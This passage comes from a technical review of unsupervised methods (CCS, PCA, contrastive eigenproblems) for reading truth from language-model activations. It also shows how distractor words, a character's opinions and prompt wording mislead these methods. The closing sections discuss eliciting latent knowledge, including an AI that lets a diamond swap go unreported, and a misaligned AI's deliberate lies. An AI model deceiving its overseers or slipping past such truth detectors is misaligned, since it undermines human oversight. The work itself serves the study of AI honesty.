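XORs may instead be a by-product of other computation. Marks gave most weight to a version of this explanation based on many correlated features. It is useful for a model to compute whether a text contains both "Michael" and "Jordan". If features are 0 or 1, the XOR of a and b is a + b − 2 × (a AND b), so a probe can read it from a, b and the feature for the pair. "Alice" and "not" have no such joint meaning, but many other features may each correlate slightly with their combination, and a probe could add up these signals.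 Marks still found it surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy.

A simpler by-product could arise from interference. If the same attention heads carry information about both features, the presence of one will slightly change how the model writes the other. In the notation above, "Shed" adds u₂ + u₃ to the activation when the answer word is "positive" and u₂ − u₃ when it is "negative". A probe can use the difference between these two vectors even if it is small, as long as it is consistent.

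*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows in a toy network how training for one function makes another readable. The network had 100 on/off inputs, with three on at a time. It had to report, for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, whether both were on, using only 1,000 neurons. Its training never involved XORs.

Each neuron ended up multiplying every input by one of two numbers, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no visible pattern. For any given pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Ignoring the other inputs, and adding a constant of 0.05, their outputs are:

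| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros appear because these neurons output zero whenever their sum is negative. Since the four groups respond in four different ways, a weighted sum of them can reproduce any function of the two inputs. To read the XOR, a probe weights the middle two groups by 20/3 and the last by −40/3. This gives 20/3 × 0.15 = 1 when only the first input is on, and 0 when neither or both are on.

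The same calculation suggests why ordinary probes usually avoid XORs. Reading a single input takes weights with a total size of 13.3, while reading the XOR takes 26.7. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use the single input. Newgas notes that this preference can reverse for some settings of the network and the penalty.

It is unclear how much learning this requires. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern appeared, which suggests that random mixing is enough, but Marks's results with a shuffled LLaMA suggest that it is not. An experiment by Fabien Roger may explain the disagreement. Roger passed artificial features through ten random layers and found that XORs became readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. Trained language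 models often represent information redundantly, and shuffling their weights may destroy that redundancy.

### What the explanations imply for probes

If XORs are by-products, they should weaken as they combine more features, and they should mostly involve features that already stand out. Researchers could then expect basic features to remain the most salient and worry mainly about prominent distractors, such as a word at the end of the prompt. If models compute XORs because they are useful, some XORs may be as salient as any basic feature, as Vicidomini's results for truth and negation suggest. Shah expected both explanations to be partly right, with usefulness accounting for the strong XORs and interference for the rest.

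The difference matters a great deal for an ordinary supervised probe. In the first case, a probe trained on one kind of text should lose some accuracy on another. In the second, it can become systematically wrong, as the affirmative direction did on negated statements, and the error would not show up in training if the second feature never varied in the training data. Varying that feature would fix the problem, but nobody can vary every feature that a model represents.

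Any general advantage that basic features have over XORs does not protect CCS or PCA on contrast differences from distractors. The basic features are already gone before these methods look for a direction, so truth competes only with other XORs involving the answer word. Shah suggested that truth may still be a basic feature to the model, even though the contrast pair defines it as an XOR. That would help only if the model represents truth strongly at the token where the researchers read the activation.

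XORs also cast doubt on CCS's successes. Marks had long been surprised that the small models in the original paper did so well on complicated prompts, and proposed that XORs of simple word features might be the reason. If a review contains the word "great" and the answer word is "positive", the text is probably true, and if only one of the two is present, it is probably false. If a model represents whether these words match, CCS can find a direction that classifies many film reviews correctly, even if the model does not represent the reviewer's opinion.

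## When PCA isolates one clean direction

After normalisation and subtraction, two features remain in the contrast differences of the banana and shed experiment, each as a product with the answer word:

c = 2b·u₃ + 2y·u₄

As before, b is 1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana", and y is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. PCA on contrast differences sorts the reviews by whichever feature dominates the first principal component. The dominant feature depends on the lengths of u₃ and u₄, how evenly each feature splits the reviews, whether the two features are correlated, and how much noise there is.

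### The longer vector wins

Suppose that u₃ has length 3, u₄ has length 1, and the two are at right angles. Half the reviews end in each word, half are positive, and the word is independent of the sentiment. The differences are 6 or −6 along u₃, with a variance of 36, and 2 or −2 along u₄, with a variance of 4. PCA orders directions by variance, so the first principal component is u₃ and the second is u₄. Splitting the reviews by the first component therefore separates them by their random word and gets half of the sentiments right.

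The same numbers determine the result of k-means, which looks for the two groups with the least variance inside them. Grouping the reviews by random word leaves a variance of 4 inside the groups, while grouping them by sentiment leaves 36, so k-means favors the random word.

A distractor needs only slightly more variance than sentiment to become the first principal component. If u₃ were 10% longer than u₄ instead of three times as long, its variance would be 21% larger, and without noise PCA would still sort every review by the random word. If u₃ were slightly shorter than u₄, PCA would sort every review by sentiment. A small change in the prompt or the layer could therefore move the accuracy from 100% to 50%.

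### How evenly a feature splits the reviews

Variance also depends on how many reviews fall on each side. If a share p of the reviews ends in "Shed", the average of b is 2p − 1 and its variance is

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 for an even split, 0.36 for 90 to 10, and 0.04 for 99 to 1. The variance along u₃ is therefore 36 × 4p(1 − p), which is less than truth's variance of 4 only if the random words split more unevenly than about 97 to 3.

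Many accidental features of a dataset are rare, which limits the harm they can do. A feature present in 5% of the prompts has 0.19 times the variance it would have at an even split, so its vector must be about 2.3 times as long as truth's before PCA ranks it above truth. At 1% of the prompts, it must be five times as long. If a rare feature does become the top component, a threshold at zero still separates the prompts that have it from those that lack it. At a split of 90 to 10, for example, centring moves b from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −1.8, still on opposite sides of zero.

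The rule also applies to truth. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the variance along u₄ falls from 4 to 1.44, and the random words would have to split 99 to 1 for truth to have the larger variance. The results of Canavan and colleagues on unbalanced training sets only partly fit this rule.

PCA finds no direction when every contrast pair differs by exactly the same vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers this ideal case for *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Researchers often derive that direction from contrast pairs in which the first half always shows the behaviour they want. In the ideal case, the average of the differences equals the shared vector, but the first principal component is undefined because the differences do not vary. Contrast pairs for unsupervised methods avoid this only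 because the true answer is sometimes in the first half and sometimes in the second.

### Correlated features and near ties

Farquhar and colleagues assigned the random words by chance, but a distractor in a real dataset may be related to the right answer. Suppose that b and y have a correlation of 0.5, which means that they match in 75% of the reviews. The variances along u₃ and u₄ are still 36 and 4, but the two projections now have a covariance of 6 × 2 × 0.5 = 6. The first principal component lies at an angle θ to u₃, where

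tan 2θ = (2 × 6) / (36 − 4) = 0.375

This tilts the direction about 10 degrees towards truth. A review's projection onto it is about 5.9b + 0.36y, which always has the same sign as b, so the tilt does not change how any review is classified. PCA still sorts the reviews entirely by random word, but its accuracy on sentiment is 75% because the word agrees with the sentiment that often. A researcher who had not measured distractor accuracy could easily mistake this for partial success at finding truth.

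The second component, at right angles to the first, gives about 2y − 1.1b. Its sign always matches y, so here it classifies every review correctly.

When the two variances are nearly equal, the direction PCA finds is unstable. If u₃ and u₄ both have length 1 and the features are uncorrelated, every direction between them has a variance of 4, so PCA could return any of them. Even a slight correlation puts the first component exactly halfway between the two. Its projection is large when b and y match and zero when they differ, so half of the classifications depend on noise. Accuracy is about 75% on both the sentiment and the random word.

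In a sample of 400 reviews, unrelated features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 by chance. This correlation tilts the first component by about 1 degree if the features' vectors have lengths 3 and 1, but by about 23 degrees if the lengths are 1.05 and 1. The general rule is the Davis–Kahan theorem, which *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) uses to bound the error of PCA. The sine of the angle between the true and the disturbed direction is at most the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the variances. A large gap therefore keeps a direction stable, even if it is the distractor's.

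### Noise and the number of reviews

So far the differences have contained only two features. In real activations, thousands of other things vary as well, and PCA has to estimate its direction from a limited number of reviews. Nadler analyses the *spiked covariance model*, in which one feature varies along a single direction and independent noise of equal variance affects every direction. With many dimensions and many samples, PCA recovers something of the feature's direction only if

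signal variance / noise variance > √(dimensions / samples)

The noise variance here is the variance along any one direction. Below the threshold, the direction that PCA returns is unrelated to the feature. Above it, if r is the ratio on the left and n/d is the number of samples divided by the number of dimensions, the cosine similarity R between PCA's direction and the true one is given by

R² = (r²·n/d − 1) / (r²·n/d + r)

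Take activations with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-2-7b, and 1,024 contrast pairs. There are four dimensions per pair, so the threshold is √4 = 2. The two features from the example then fare as follows, with each one considered separately:

| Feature | Signal variance | Cosine similarity, noise variance 1 | Cosine similarity, noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 36 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
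| Truth | 4 | 0.61 | 0 |

At the higher noise level, PCA cannot find truth even without a distractor, but it still finds the random word. Collecting more reviews would help, but it would take more than 4,096 pairs to bring truth above the threshold. At the lower noise level, PCA's direction for truth would classify about 89% of new reviews correctly, compared with 98% for the true direction.

The threshold exists because noise with equal variance in all directions has unequal variance in a small sample. With 1,024 pairs, 4,096 dimensions and a noise variance of 1, some direction will have a sample variance of about 9 by chance. The direction for truth has a variance of 5 (4 from truth and 1 from noise), which sampling inflates to about 10, only slightly above the largest variance from noise alone.

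Other statisticians had derived versions of these formulas, and *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) still treats them as the classical benchmark for PCA with many dimensions. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 examples for most of their datasets, which would raise the threshold to about 2.6 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Nadler also shows that the threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions and samples. In a finite dataset, PCA does not fail at a fixed noise level, but as noise increases, its direction can still suddenly lose its relation to the feature when some noise direction has, by chance, more variance than the feature.

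### Why real activations are harder

The assumption that noise is equal in every direction does not hold for language models. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) summarises earlier findings that activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate similarity measures. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a single layer's additions to Llama's activations are concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

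The threshold is higher when some directions are noisier than others. Nadler calculates how much higher for data with many more dimensions than samples. If the standard deviation of the noise variances across directions equals their average, the signal needs to be about 40% stronger to reach the threshold.

A few very noisy directions can do more damage than that. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the variances inside a transformer's feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, as a power law. The k-th largest variance is proportional to 1/k^α, where α sets how steeply the variance falls with rank. If α is 1 and there are 4,096 directions, the largest variance is about 460 times the average. A feature could then have more than four times the average variance and still rank only about hundredth.

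These measurements concern activations or layer outputs, while PCA on contrast differences uses what remains after subtracting one half of each pair from the other. Much of the variation the two halves share should cancel, so the differences are probably easier to work with. How much easier depends on how closely the halves match.

In a discussion of the banana and shed experiment, Sam Marks told Rohin Shah that he had made many PCA plots of true and false statements without seeing an XOR. Shah replied that the distractor has to be clean, because PCA may otherwise pick up other sources of variance. "Banana" and "Shed" are about as clean as a distractor can be. Each appears in exactly half of the prompts, which gives the feature its maximum variance. The words are also unrelated to the reviews and stand at the token where the researchers read the activation. These conditions help PCA find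 the random word for the same reasons they would help it find truth.

### Accuracy component by component

Schouten and Bloem classified examples from nine datasets with each of the first five principal components of the contrast differences, to see where truth ranks among them. They used activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, taken at the answer word and again at the full stop after it. The table compares the first component, which PCA on contrast differences uses, with the most accurate of the next four.

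| Dataset | Answer word: first | Answer word: best of the next four | Full stop: first | Full stop: best of the next four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between numbers | 100% | 57% (fifth) | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 67% (fifth) | 99% | 61% (fifth) |
| City locations | 99% | 63% (second) | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 54% (fifth) | 53% | 92% (second) |
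| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 58% (second) | 87% | 53% (fifth) |
| EntailmentBank (science facts) | 82% | 58% (fourth) | 86% | 61% (third) |
| SNLI (inference between sentences) | 77% | 77% (third) | 81% | 67% (second) |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 54% | 71% (second) | 49% | 65% (fifth) |
| RTE (inference between sentences) | 49% | 68% (second) | 58% | 66% (second) |

The first component was at least as accurate as any other on seven of the nine datasets at the answer word, but on only four at the full stop. At the full stop, it was close to chance on city locations, Amazon reviews and comparisons between numbers, while a later component classified more than 90% of the examples correctly.

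The lower scores in the table call for more caution because picking the best of several components after looking at the labels inflates the result. The 97% on city locations leaves little doubt that the component tracks truth, but 65% on COPA at the full stop is weak evidence. On SNLI at the answer word, two components each scored 77%, close to the 75% that a near tie between truth and another feature would produce. A partial correlation between truth and another feature would produce similar scores.

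### Replacing variance with a score for contrast

Schouten and Bloem suspected that PCA failed at the full stop because it tended to select directions with high overall variance. Their alternative, a *contrastive eigenproblem*, scores each direction by how strongly the two halves of a pair contrast along it, relative to how much the activations vary along it overall.

Solving an eigenproblem for a symmetric matrix, the kind used here, gives a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If the matrix encodes a way of scoring directions, each eigenvector's eigenvalue is its score, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the highest score of any direction. PCA on contrast differences is an eigenproblem in which a direction's score is the variance of the differences along it.

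Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the projections of the two normalised halves onto a direction. The first version of the method, *difference-relative contrast* (DRC), subtracts the variation of the halves from the variation of their difference:

DRC score = average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² − average of [(s⁺)² + (s⁻)²] = −2 × average of (s⁺ · s⁻)

This keeps the part of PCA's objective that rewards opposite signs and drops the part that rewards large projections. The second version, *ratio-relative contrast* (RRC), divides the two quantities instead of subtracting them. The ratio is 2 when the halves are always equal and opposite, 1 when they are unrelated, and 0 when they are identical.

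Three directions show how the scores differ. Along the first, truth gives projections of 1 and −1. Along the second, the random word gives 3 and −3, so its projection reverses with the answer word. Along the third, a shared feature gives 22 in one half and 18 in the other, so the answer word only changes its strength slightly. (These are the values for one type of prompt, and both signs reverse for the other type.)

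| Direction | s⁺ and s⁻ | Variance of the difference (PCA) | DRC score | RRC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Random word, reversing | 3 and −3 | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Shared feature, hardly changing | 22 and 18 | 16 | −792 | 0.02 |

PCA ranks the shared feature above truth, because a small change in a very large feature can be larger than the whole effect of truth. Both contrastive scores rank the shared feature last. If features like this dominated at the full stop, the contrastive scores should do much better there, and they did. DRC reached 99% on city locations, where PCA had 51%, and 93% on both Amazon reviews and number comparisons, where PCA had 53% and 56%.

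CCS was also accurate at the full stop, scoring 98–99% on city locations and 92–93% on Amazon reviews. This qualifies the view that the consistency condition contributes little. The condition matters when a large feature that both halves share fails to cancel, which rarely happened at the answer word. Reading a later token, as the banana and shed experiment did, therefore better explains why PCA lost the sentiment than why CCS did.

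The new scores do not stop a random word that reverses with the answer word from outranking truth. DRC gives the random word 18 and truth 2. RRC scores them equally without noise, but if each half also contains independent noise with a variance of 1, the random word scores 38/20 = 1.9 and truth scores 6/4 = 1.5, because the random word's vector is longer. Schouten and Bloem did not test their method on prompts with random words, but a distractor this strong would outscore truth under either version.

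DRC and RRC are eigenproblems with exact solutions, so they need no random starting point. Where CCS gave the same accuracy from all 30 starts, both methods matched it almost exactly. Where CCS varied, they usually fell between its best and worst results. On SNLI at the answer word, for example, DRC reached 82% and RRC 73%.

### Two meanings of "the direction of a feature"

Schouten and Bloem had also hoped that the eigenproblems would separate two things that researchers call a feature's direction. One is the direction an activation moves in when the feature changes value, which is useful for steering. The other, which a probe needs for classification, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two values.

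A probe along a feature's own direction isolates that feature when every other feature is at right angles to it. Suppose instead that the random word has direction u₃ = (3, 0) and sentiment has direction u₄ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. Changing a review's sentiment moves the contrast difference along u₄. But the output of a probe along u₄ also depends on the random word, which adds 3 or −3, while sentiment adds only 2 or −2. The probe that is unaffected by the random word points along (0, 1), 30 degrees from u₄.

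Solving the eigenproblem for movement or for classification gives the same directions, so the method cannot distinguish the two. PCA has a similar limitation because its components must be orthogonal, even if the model's features are not. A single direction is therefore clean for both movement and classification only if the feature barely overlaps with anything else that varies.

### What one outstanding eigenvalue tells a researcher

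CCS returns one direction and PCA on contrast differences uses one, but solving an eigenproblem gives every direction a score, its eigenvalue. Schouten and Bloem propose looking at how the eigenvalues are distributed. If the contrast pairs differ in a single feature and the model represents it along one direction, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Several large eigenvalues suggest that the pairs also differ in something else.

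They plotted the ten largest DRC eigenvalues for each dataset at the answer word. For Amazon reviews, where CCS reached 94% accuracy from every starting point, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the others. For COPA, the first two stood out. For SNLI, where CCS's accuracy depended heavily on its starting point, the values were more spread out.

The check needs no labels, so a researcher could run it on questions nobody can answer. It could show that a dataset mixes several features before anyone relies on a probe's output. However, Schouten and Bloem judged the gaps by eye on nine datasets, one model and one layer, and gave no rule for how large a gap has to be.

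A large gap between the first two eigenvalues does not show which feature the pairs isolate. In the example above, the DRC score is 18 for the random word and 2 for truth, so the first eigenvalue is nine times the second. A researcher would correctly conclude that one feature dominates the contrast, but might then assume that this feature is truth. If the two scores were closer, the check would flag a problem, so a distractor is most likely to go unnoticed when it is strongest.

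PCA cannot distinguish truth from any other feature that reverses with the answer word, and Farquhar and colleagues proved the same of the CCS loss. The eigenvalues show how many such features there are and how strong each one is, but not what they represent.

A controlled design can show what each direction represents. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, affirmative or negated and with the right or the wrong country, and formed all six possible pairs. Truth, negation and the choice of country each differ in four of the six pairs, so the design does not favour any of them. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements with the right country from those with the wrong one, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

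Truth ranked first here, but in the small Qwen model that Vicidomini studied, the XOR of truth and negation was stronger than truth. The studies used different models and sets of pairs, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that the ranking has to be measured for each model and set of pairs. In both studies, the researchers could identify the directions only because they had controlled the features and knew their values.

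### COPA, where truth comes second

On the unmodified COPA questions, DRC's top direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones. At the answer token, which in this dataset is the number of a choice, CCS had a median accuracy of 55% but reached 68% from its best initialization. This suggests that the model represented at least some of the information needed to answer the questions.

The top direction picked the right answer only 53% of the time and closely followed pleasantness instead. For "The scientist conducted an experiment", the answer "She fabricated her data" had a projection of 3.91 and "She validated her theory" had −2.94. For "The girl desired her parent's approval", running away from home and obeying her parent's rules were at opposite ends. Where neither answer was clearly pleasant or unpleasant, both projections were close to zero. After "I pushed the gas pedal", the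 car accelerating and the car door opening had projections of 0.04 and 0.33.

In the formula, b now represents which of the two choices is more pleasant, and its product with the answer word represents whether the text endorses the pleasant choice. That product survives normalisation for the same reason as the random word did. Pleasantness also splits the questions fairly evenly and is only weakly related to the right answer, so it meets the conditions under which PCA returns a distractor.

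DRC's second direction was about as accurate as the second principal component (70% versus 71%), so the eigenproblem did not rank truth any higher than PCA had. DRC did provide evidence that a second direction was worth examining. Identifying it as the truth direction still required labels, because two directions with unknown signs give four possible sets of answers.

The evidence that the top direction tracks pleasantness comes from a few examples. Schouten and Bloem did not label every answer's sentiment and calculate how well the direction predicts it, as Farquhar and colleagues could do with their random words. The examples are consistent enough to make the interpretation plausible, but the direction might represent something related, such as conflict or harm.

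Reading extreme examples could still work on questions whose answers nobody knows, because a reader can recognise an unpleasant answer without knowing whether it is correct. It would be much less useful if the distractor were a plausible opinion about the question, since a direction that tracks someone's beliefs could look very similar to one that tracks truth.

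## Opinions of a character and the wording of the prompt

Random words are unlikely distractors in practice, but real texts often include people's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with a character called Alice, who has views about the right answer, and a third that changes only the instructions before a question.

### When Alice states her opinion

The researchers introduced Alice as an expert at classifying film reviews and added that everyone agrees with her and always copies her answers. They followed the review with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. They ended the prompt with "What do you think? I think it is" and the answer word.

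CCS, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla all closely matched Alice's opinion and failed to predict the reviews' sentiment. CCS probes trained from different starting points no longer disagreed with one another, as they had with "Banana" and "Shed". In the PCA plot, the reviews grouped mainly by Alice's opinion and, within each group, by sentiment, so the model still represented both.

In the random-word experiment, the researchers took activations from a token after the answer word, which may have made the sentiment harder to find. That cannot explain the result with Alice, where the last token is the answer word. The choice of layer cannot explain it either, because the problem appeared at every Chinchilla layer they tested.

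A similar pattern appeared on BoolQ and DBpedia and with both T5 models. The experiments also varied how often the prompt gave Alice's opinion, from not at all to seven times. One mention was enough to distract the methods on Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL, the instruction-tuned model, needed more, so the main results for that model use five mentions, including sentences such as "She is sure you also think it is positive." Even then, CCS found Alice's opinion from only some starting points.

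As with the random word, normalisation does not remove the product of Alice's opinion and the answer word, which shows whether the two agree. This product is useful for predicting text, because people often repeat an answer that somebody has just given.

### What the probes may have detected

Farquhar and colleagues say they do not know whether the probes track Alice's opinion. The probes may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt are the same word. A network could compare the two words without representing Alice.

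Vikrant Varma, one of the DeepMind researchers, raised another possibility in an interview with Filan (2024). The prompt encourages the model to continue with Alice's answer, because everyone supposedly copies her. The probe may therefore detect whether the answer word is the one the model predicted would come next. That would be a serious failure for CCS, whose main purpose was to recover the truth even when a model's output is misleading.

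All three explanations predict the same results on the researchers' prompts. To tell them apart, someone could train a probe on those prompts and test it on two new kinds of prompt, one in which Alice expresses her opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", and one in which everyone always contradicts her.

| What the probe detects | Original prompts | Alice uses other words | Everyone contradicts Alice |
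|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer agrees with Alice | Matches Alice | Matches Alice | Matches Alice |
| Whether two words are the same | Matches Alice | Chance | Matches Alice |
| Whether the model expected the answer | Matches Alice | Matches Alice | Opposite of Alice |

Farquhar and colleagues report no such tests. Their extra sentences about Alice's opinion all repeat the answer word, so their experiment on the number of mentions does not distinguish between the explanations either.

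The accuracy figures also make the right answer look clearer than it is. "I think it is positive" describes the speaker's opinion, and a speaker who always copies Alice thinks so whenever she does. On a literal reading, a probe that matches Alice's opinion therefore correctly classifies the sentence as true or false.

A researcher who wanted the sentiment of the reviews would get the wrong answers under any of these explanations. Which explanation is right still matters for the wider claim that unsupervised methods can find the beliefs of a simulated person, because a probe that only compares two words doesn't support that claim.

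### When Alice's opinion is only implied

In the next experiment, Alice never gives an opinion on the text to classify. The researchers used DBpedia, where the task is to choose a text's topic from two options, and made half of the texts about companies. Each prompt began with three examples answered by Alice. In the standard version, all her answers were correct. In the modified version, she was right about a rock album but labeled an audio company "Animal" and a drinks company "Album". This version also described her as an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "Company". Each prompt ended with the text to classify, followed by "Alice says" and the number of a choice.

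Every modified prompt contained these same solved examples, so no added word divided the prompts into two groups. To match Alice's answers, a probe has to be right about albums, animals and the other topics but wrong about companies.

A probe that matches Alice's answers is right on half of the texts overall, so accuracy on the whole dataset could not determine its sign. The researchers therefore chose the sign using only the texts that were not about companies. With that sign, the probe would score close to 100% on those texts and close to 0% on the company texts.

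With the modified prompts on Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on company texts but still did well on the other topics, so their errors were not a general failure to learn. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic even for company texts, but the PCA plot showed four distinct clusters, one for each combination of the correct choice and whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that PCA and k-means are still sensitive to the change, even though their accuracy does not show it.

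A CCS probe that matches Alice's answers reads a product of three features: the answer word, the correct choice and whether the text is about a company. Probes evidently learned this product in the Alice experiment. Learning a similar product could have left some probes in the banana and shed experiment at chance on both the sentiment and the random word.

Comparing two words cannot explain this result, because the prompt contains no answer from Alice to the final question. The other two objections still apply. A good text predictor would expect Alice to avoid "Company", and the sentence reporting her wrong answer accurately describes what she would say.

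The result also depends on one method and one model. With T5-11B, CCS was about 60% accurate on non-company texts and much more accurate on company texts, with or without the change to Alice. Its probes had mostly learned to recognise companies. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on both kinds of text under both prompts. The researchers suspected that repeating Alice's view would change T5-FLAN-XXL's results but did not test this.

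### Instructions before the question

The third experiment adds no distractor. It uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. The replies "true" and "false" form the contrast pair.

The researchers compared this default prompt with two others. The "literal" version begins by telling the model to interpret each question literally and as a question about the real world, to avoid common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" version presents the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. This text came from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had found that it made models' own answers more accurate.

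On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were more accurate with either set of instructions than with the default prompt, where accuracy was poor. The PCA plots showed no separation between true and false answers for the default prompt and some separation for the other two. The literal version also helped, so the improvement did not depend on the professor. Differences between prompts were less consistent on the other models, and most results for T5-11B were at chance.

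Farquhar and colleagues argue that instructions to read questions literally would not affect a method that detected knowledge. This inference is open to doubt because many TruthfulQA questions invite a familiar myth as an answer, so the instructions change which answer the context calls for. The instructions may also lead the model to represent the truth of the proposed answer more strongly. In that case, they changed the activations rather than the method's ability to read them.

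Their practical point does not depend on this inference. A researcher needs labels to see that the literal prompt gives better results and that the default prompt is the worst choice here. Without labels, the researcher has three reasonable prompts, three sets of answers and no principled way to choose between them.

### Reporters and simulators

The Alice experiments are small cases of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by choosing actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing copy. The footage would look fine, but the system could only have predicted it correctly by somehow representing the swap.

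They propose adding a *reporter*, a second output stage that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in ordinary language. People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. The direct translator and the human simulator would do equally well in this training, although they work very differently:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor records which object is at each point in space, the translator looks for the position of the diamond and reports it.
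- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person watching would conclude, and reports that.

After the swap, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people make any mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits those labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

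Unsupervised methods avoid the last difficulty because they have no labels to reproduce, but the consistency loss does not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose the direct translator gives a probability of 0.03 to "the diamond is there" and 0.97 to "the diamond is not there", while the human simulator gives 0.98 and 0.02 because the footage would convince a person watching it. Both pairs add up to one, so the consistency term is zero for both. The full CCS loss is then 0.03² = 0.0009 for the direct translator and 0.02² = 0.0004 for the human simulator. The wrong reporter has a slightly lower loss because the people watching would be more confident.

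### Other people's consistent beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues extend the problem from human judges to everyone whose beliefs a model might represent. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs is also roughly consistent, so a method that searches for consistency could return any of them.

In the interview with Filan, Varma gave the example of a text containing a statement that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would not, which is a clue about who is writing. If the next statement is false but Republicans would also endorse it, it is useful for the model to represent both that the statement is false and that it fits Republican opinion. Either feature could be more salient.

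Levinstein and Herrmann argued that even a stricter consistency test would accept beliefs that are coherent but mistaken. Varma expected the problem to grow as more capable models simulate more people who hold such beliefs.

The DeepMind researchers give an example that would defeat any test of consistency. A careful reasoner who believes a claim will sometimes imagine being wrong about it and work out what else would then be true. A model that does this represents two coherent pictures of the world that differ on exactly that claim. An adversary trying to deceive someone has to construct a similar alternative picture.

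Stricter tests could even make the model's own knowledge harder to identify. The researchers doubt that any powerful system will have fully coherent probabilities, because calculating them is intractable in general. A simulated person's few simple convictions might then pass a strict test more easily than the model's own large and inconsistent body of knowledge.

Varma thought it more promising to look for structural differences between how a model represents its own beliefs and how it represents other people's. A model might have to work out what is true before it can work out what somebody else believes, in which case truth would appear in earlier layers or take a shorter computation. Or a model might represent its own beliefs linearly and other people's in a more complicated way. Varma knew of no established difference of this kind.

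### The failed political test and the researchers' confidence

The DeepMind researchers also looked for direct evidence that CCS recovers the beliefs of simulated groups. They wrote statements implying a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether the probes matched the beliefs of people with that stance. The probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Varma told Filan that they often got such probes when they looked for more interesting failures, and that reading the examples in each group rarely revealed what a probe had learned.

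The experiment made the researchers less confident that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities. They still considered it 90–95% likely, although one of them put it at 75%. The results were too messy to be strong evidence against the hypothesis, but they did not support it either, so this confidence rests mainly on the conceptual argument and the Alice experiments.

Five of the researchers were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help anyone implement an alignment strategy, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They had begun with high hopes and had tried to build a lie detector that compared what CCS extracted with the model's output. Afterwards they returned to their earlier view that a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge is between very difficult and nearly impossible, and that partial solutions are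 hard but possible.

### Whether the candidates are few enough to check

In 2022, Burns hoped that researchers could tell truth apart from other truth-like features, such as what a human would say, because he expected a model to consistently represent only a few of them. A model has little reason to work out whether Bill Gates would agree with a statement unless the prompt mentions him. If researchers could find all the candidate features, they would only have to pick the right one. Burns expected this to take between one and three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not make much difference.

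Burns also suggested ways to choose among the candidates without labels. On questions too hard for any human, the candidate for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the candidate for the model's own belief should be confident. Another candidate might represent what a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, would say. Its lies have to be deliberate, so they should be easier to predict from the activations involved in simulating the system than from those involved in representing the truth.

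The test for human opinion relies on people knowing that they do not know the answer, so it fails in the story of the vault, where the people watching the footage are confident and wrong. The DeepMind researchers add that a simulated agent need not be human. A model could represent the beliefs of another highly capable system, which would be as confident about hard questions as the model itself.

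The Alice experiments do not refute Burns's claim about numbers, because their prompts explicitly mention Alice's views, which is the exception Burns allowed for. They do show that one prompt can make an additional candidate the most salient one. A researcher could vary the prompts and keep only the features that recur. This would work only if the model's own knowledge also recurred, and in the TruthfulQA experiment true and false answers were not visibly separated with the default prompt.

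Listing the candidates is also difficult. Burns proposed finding one feature, then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Requiring only a new direction would not be enough, because Roger's 20 perpendicular probes may all have captured the same distinction between true and false texts.

### Whether a base model has knowledge of its own

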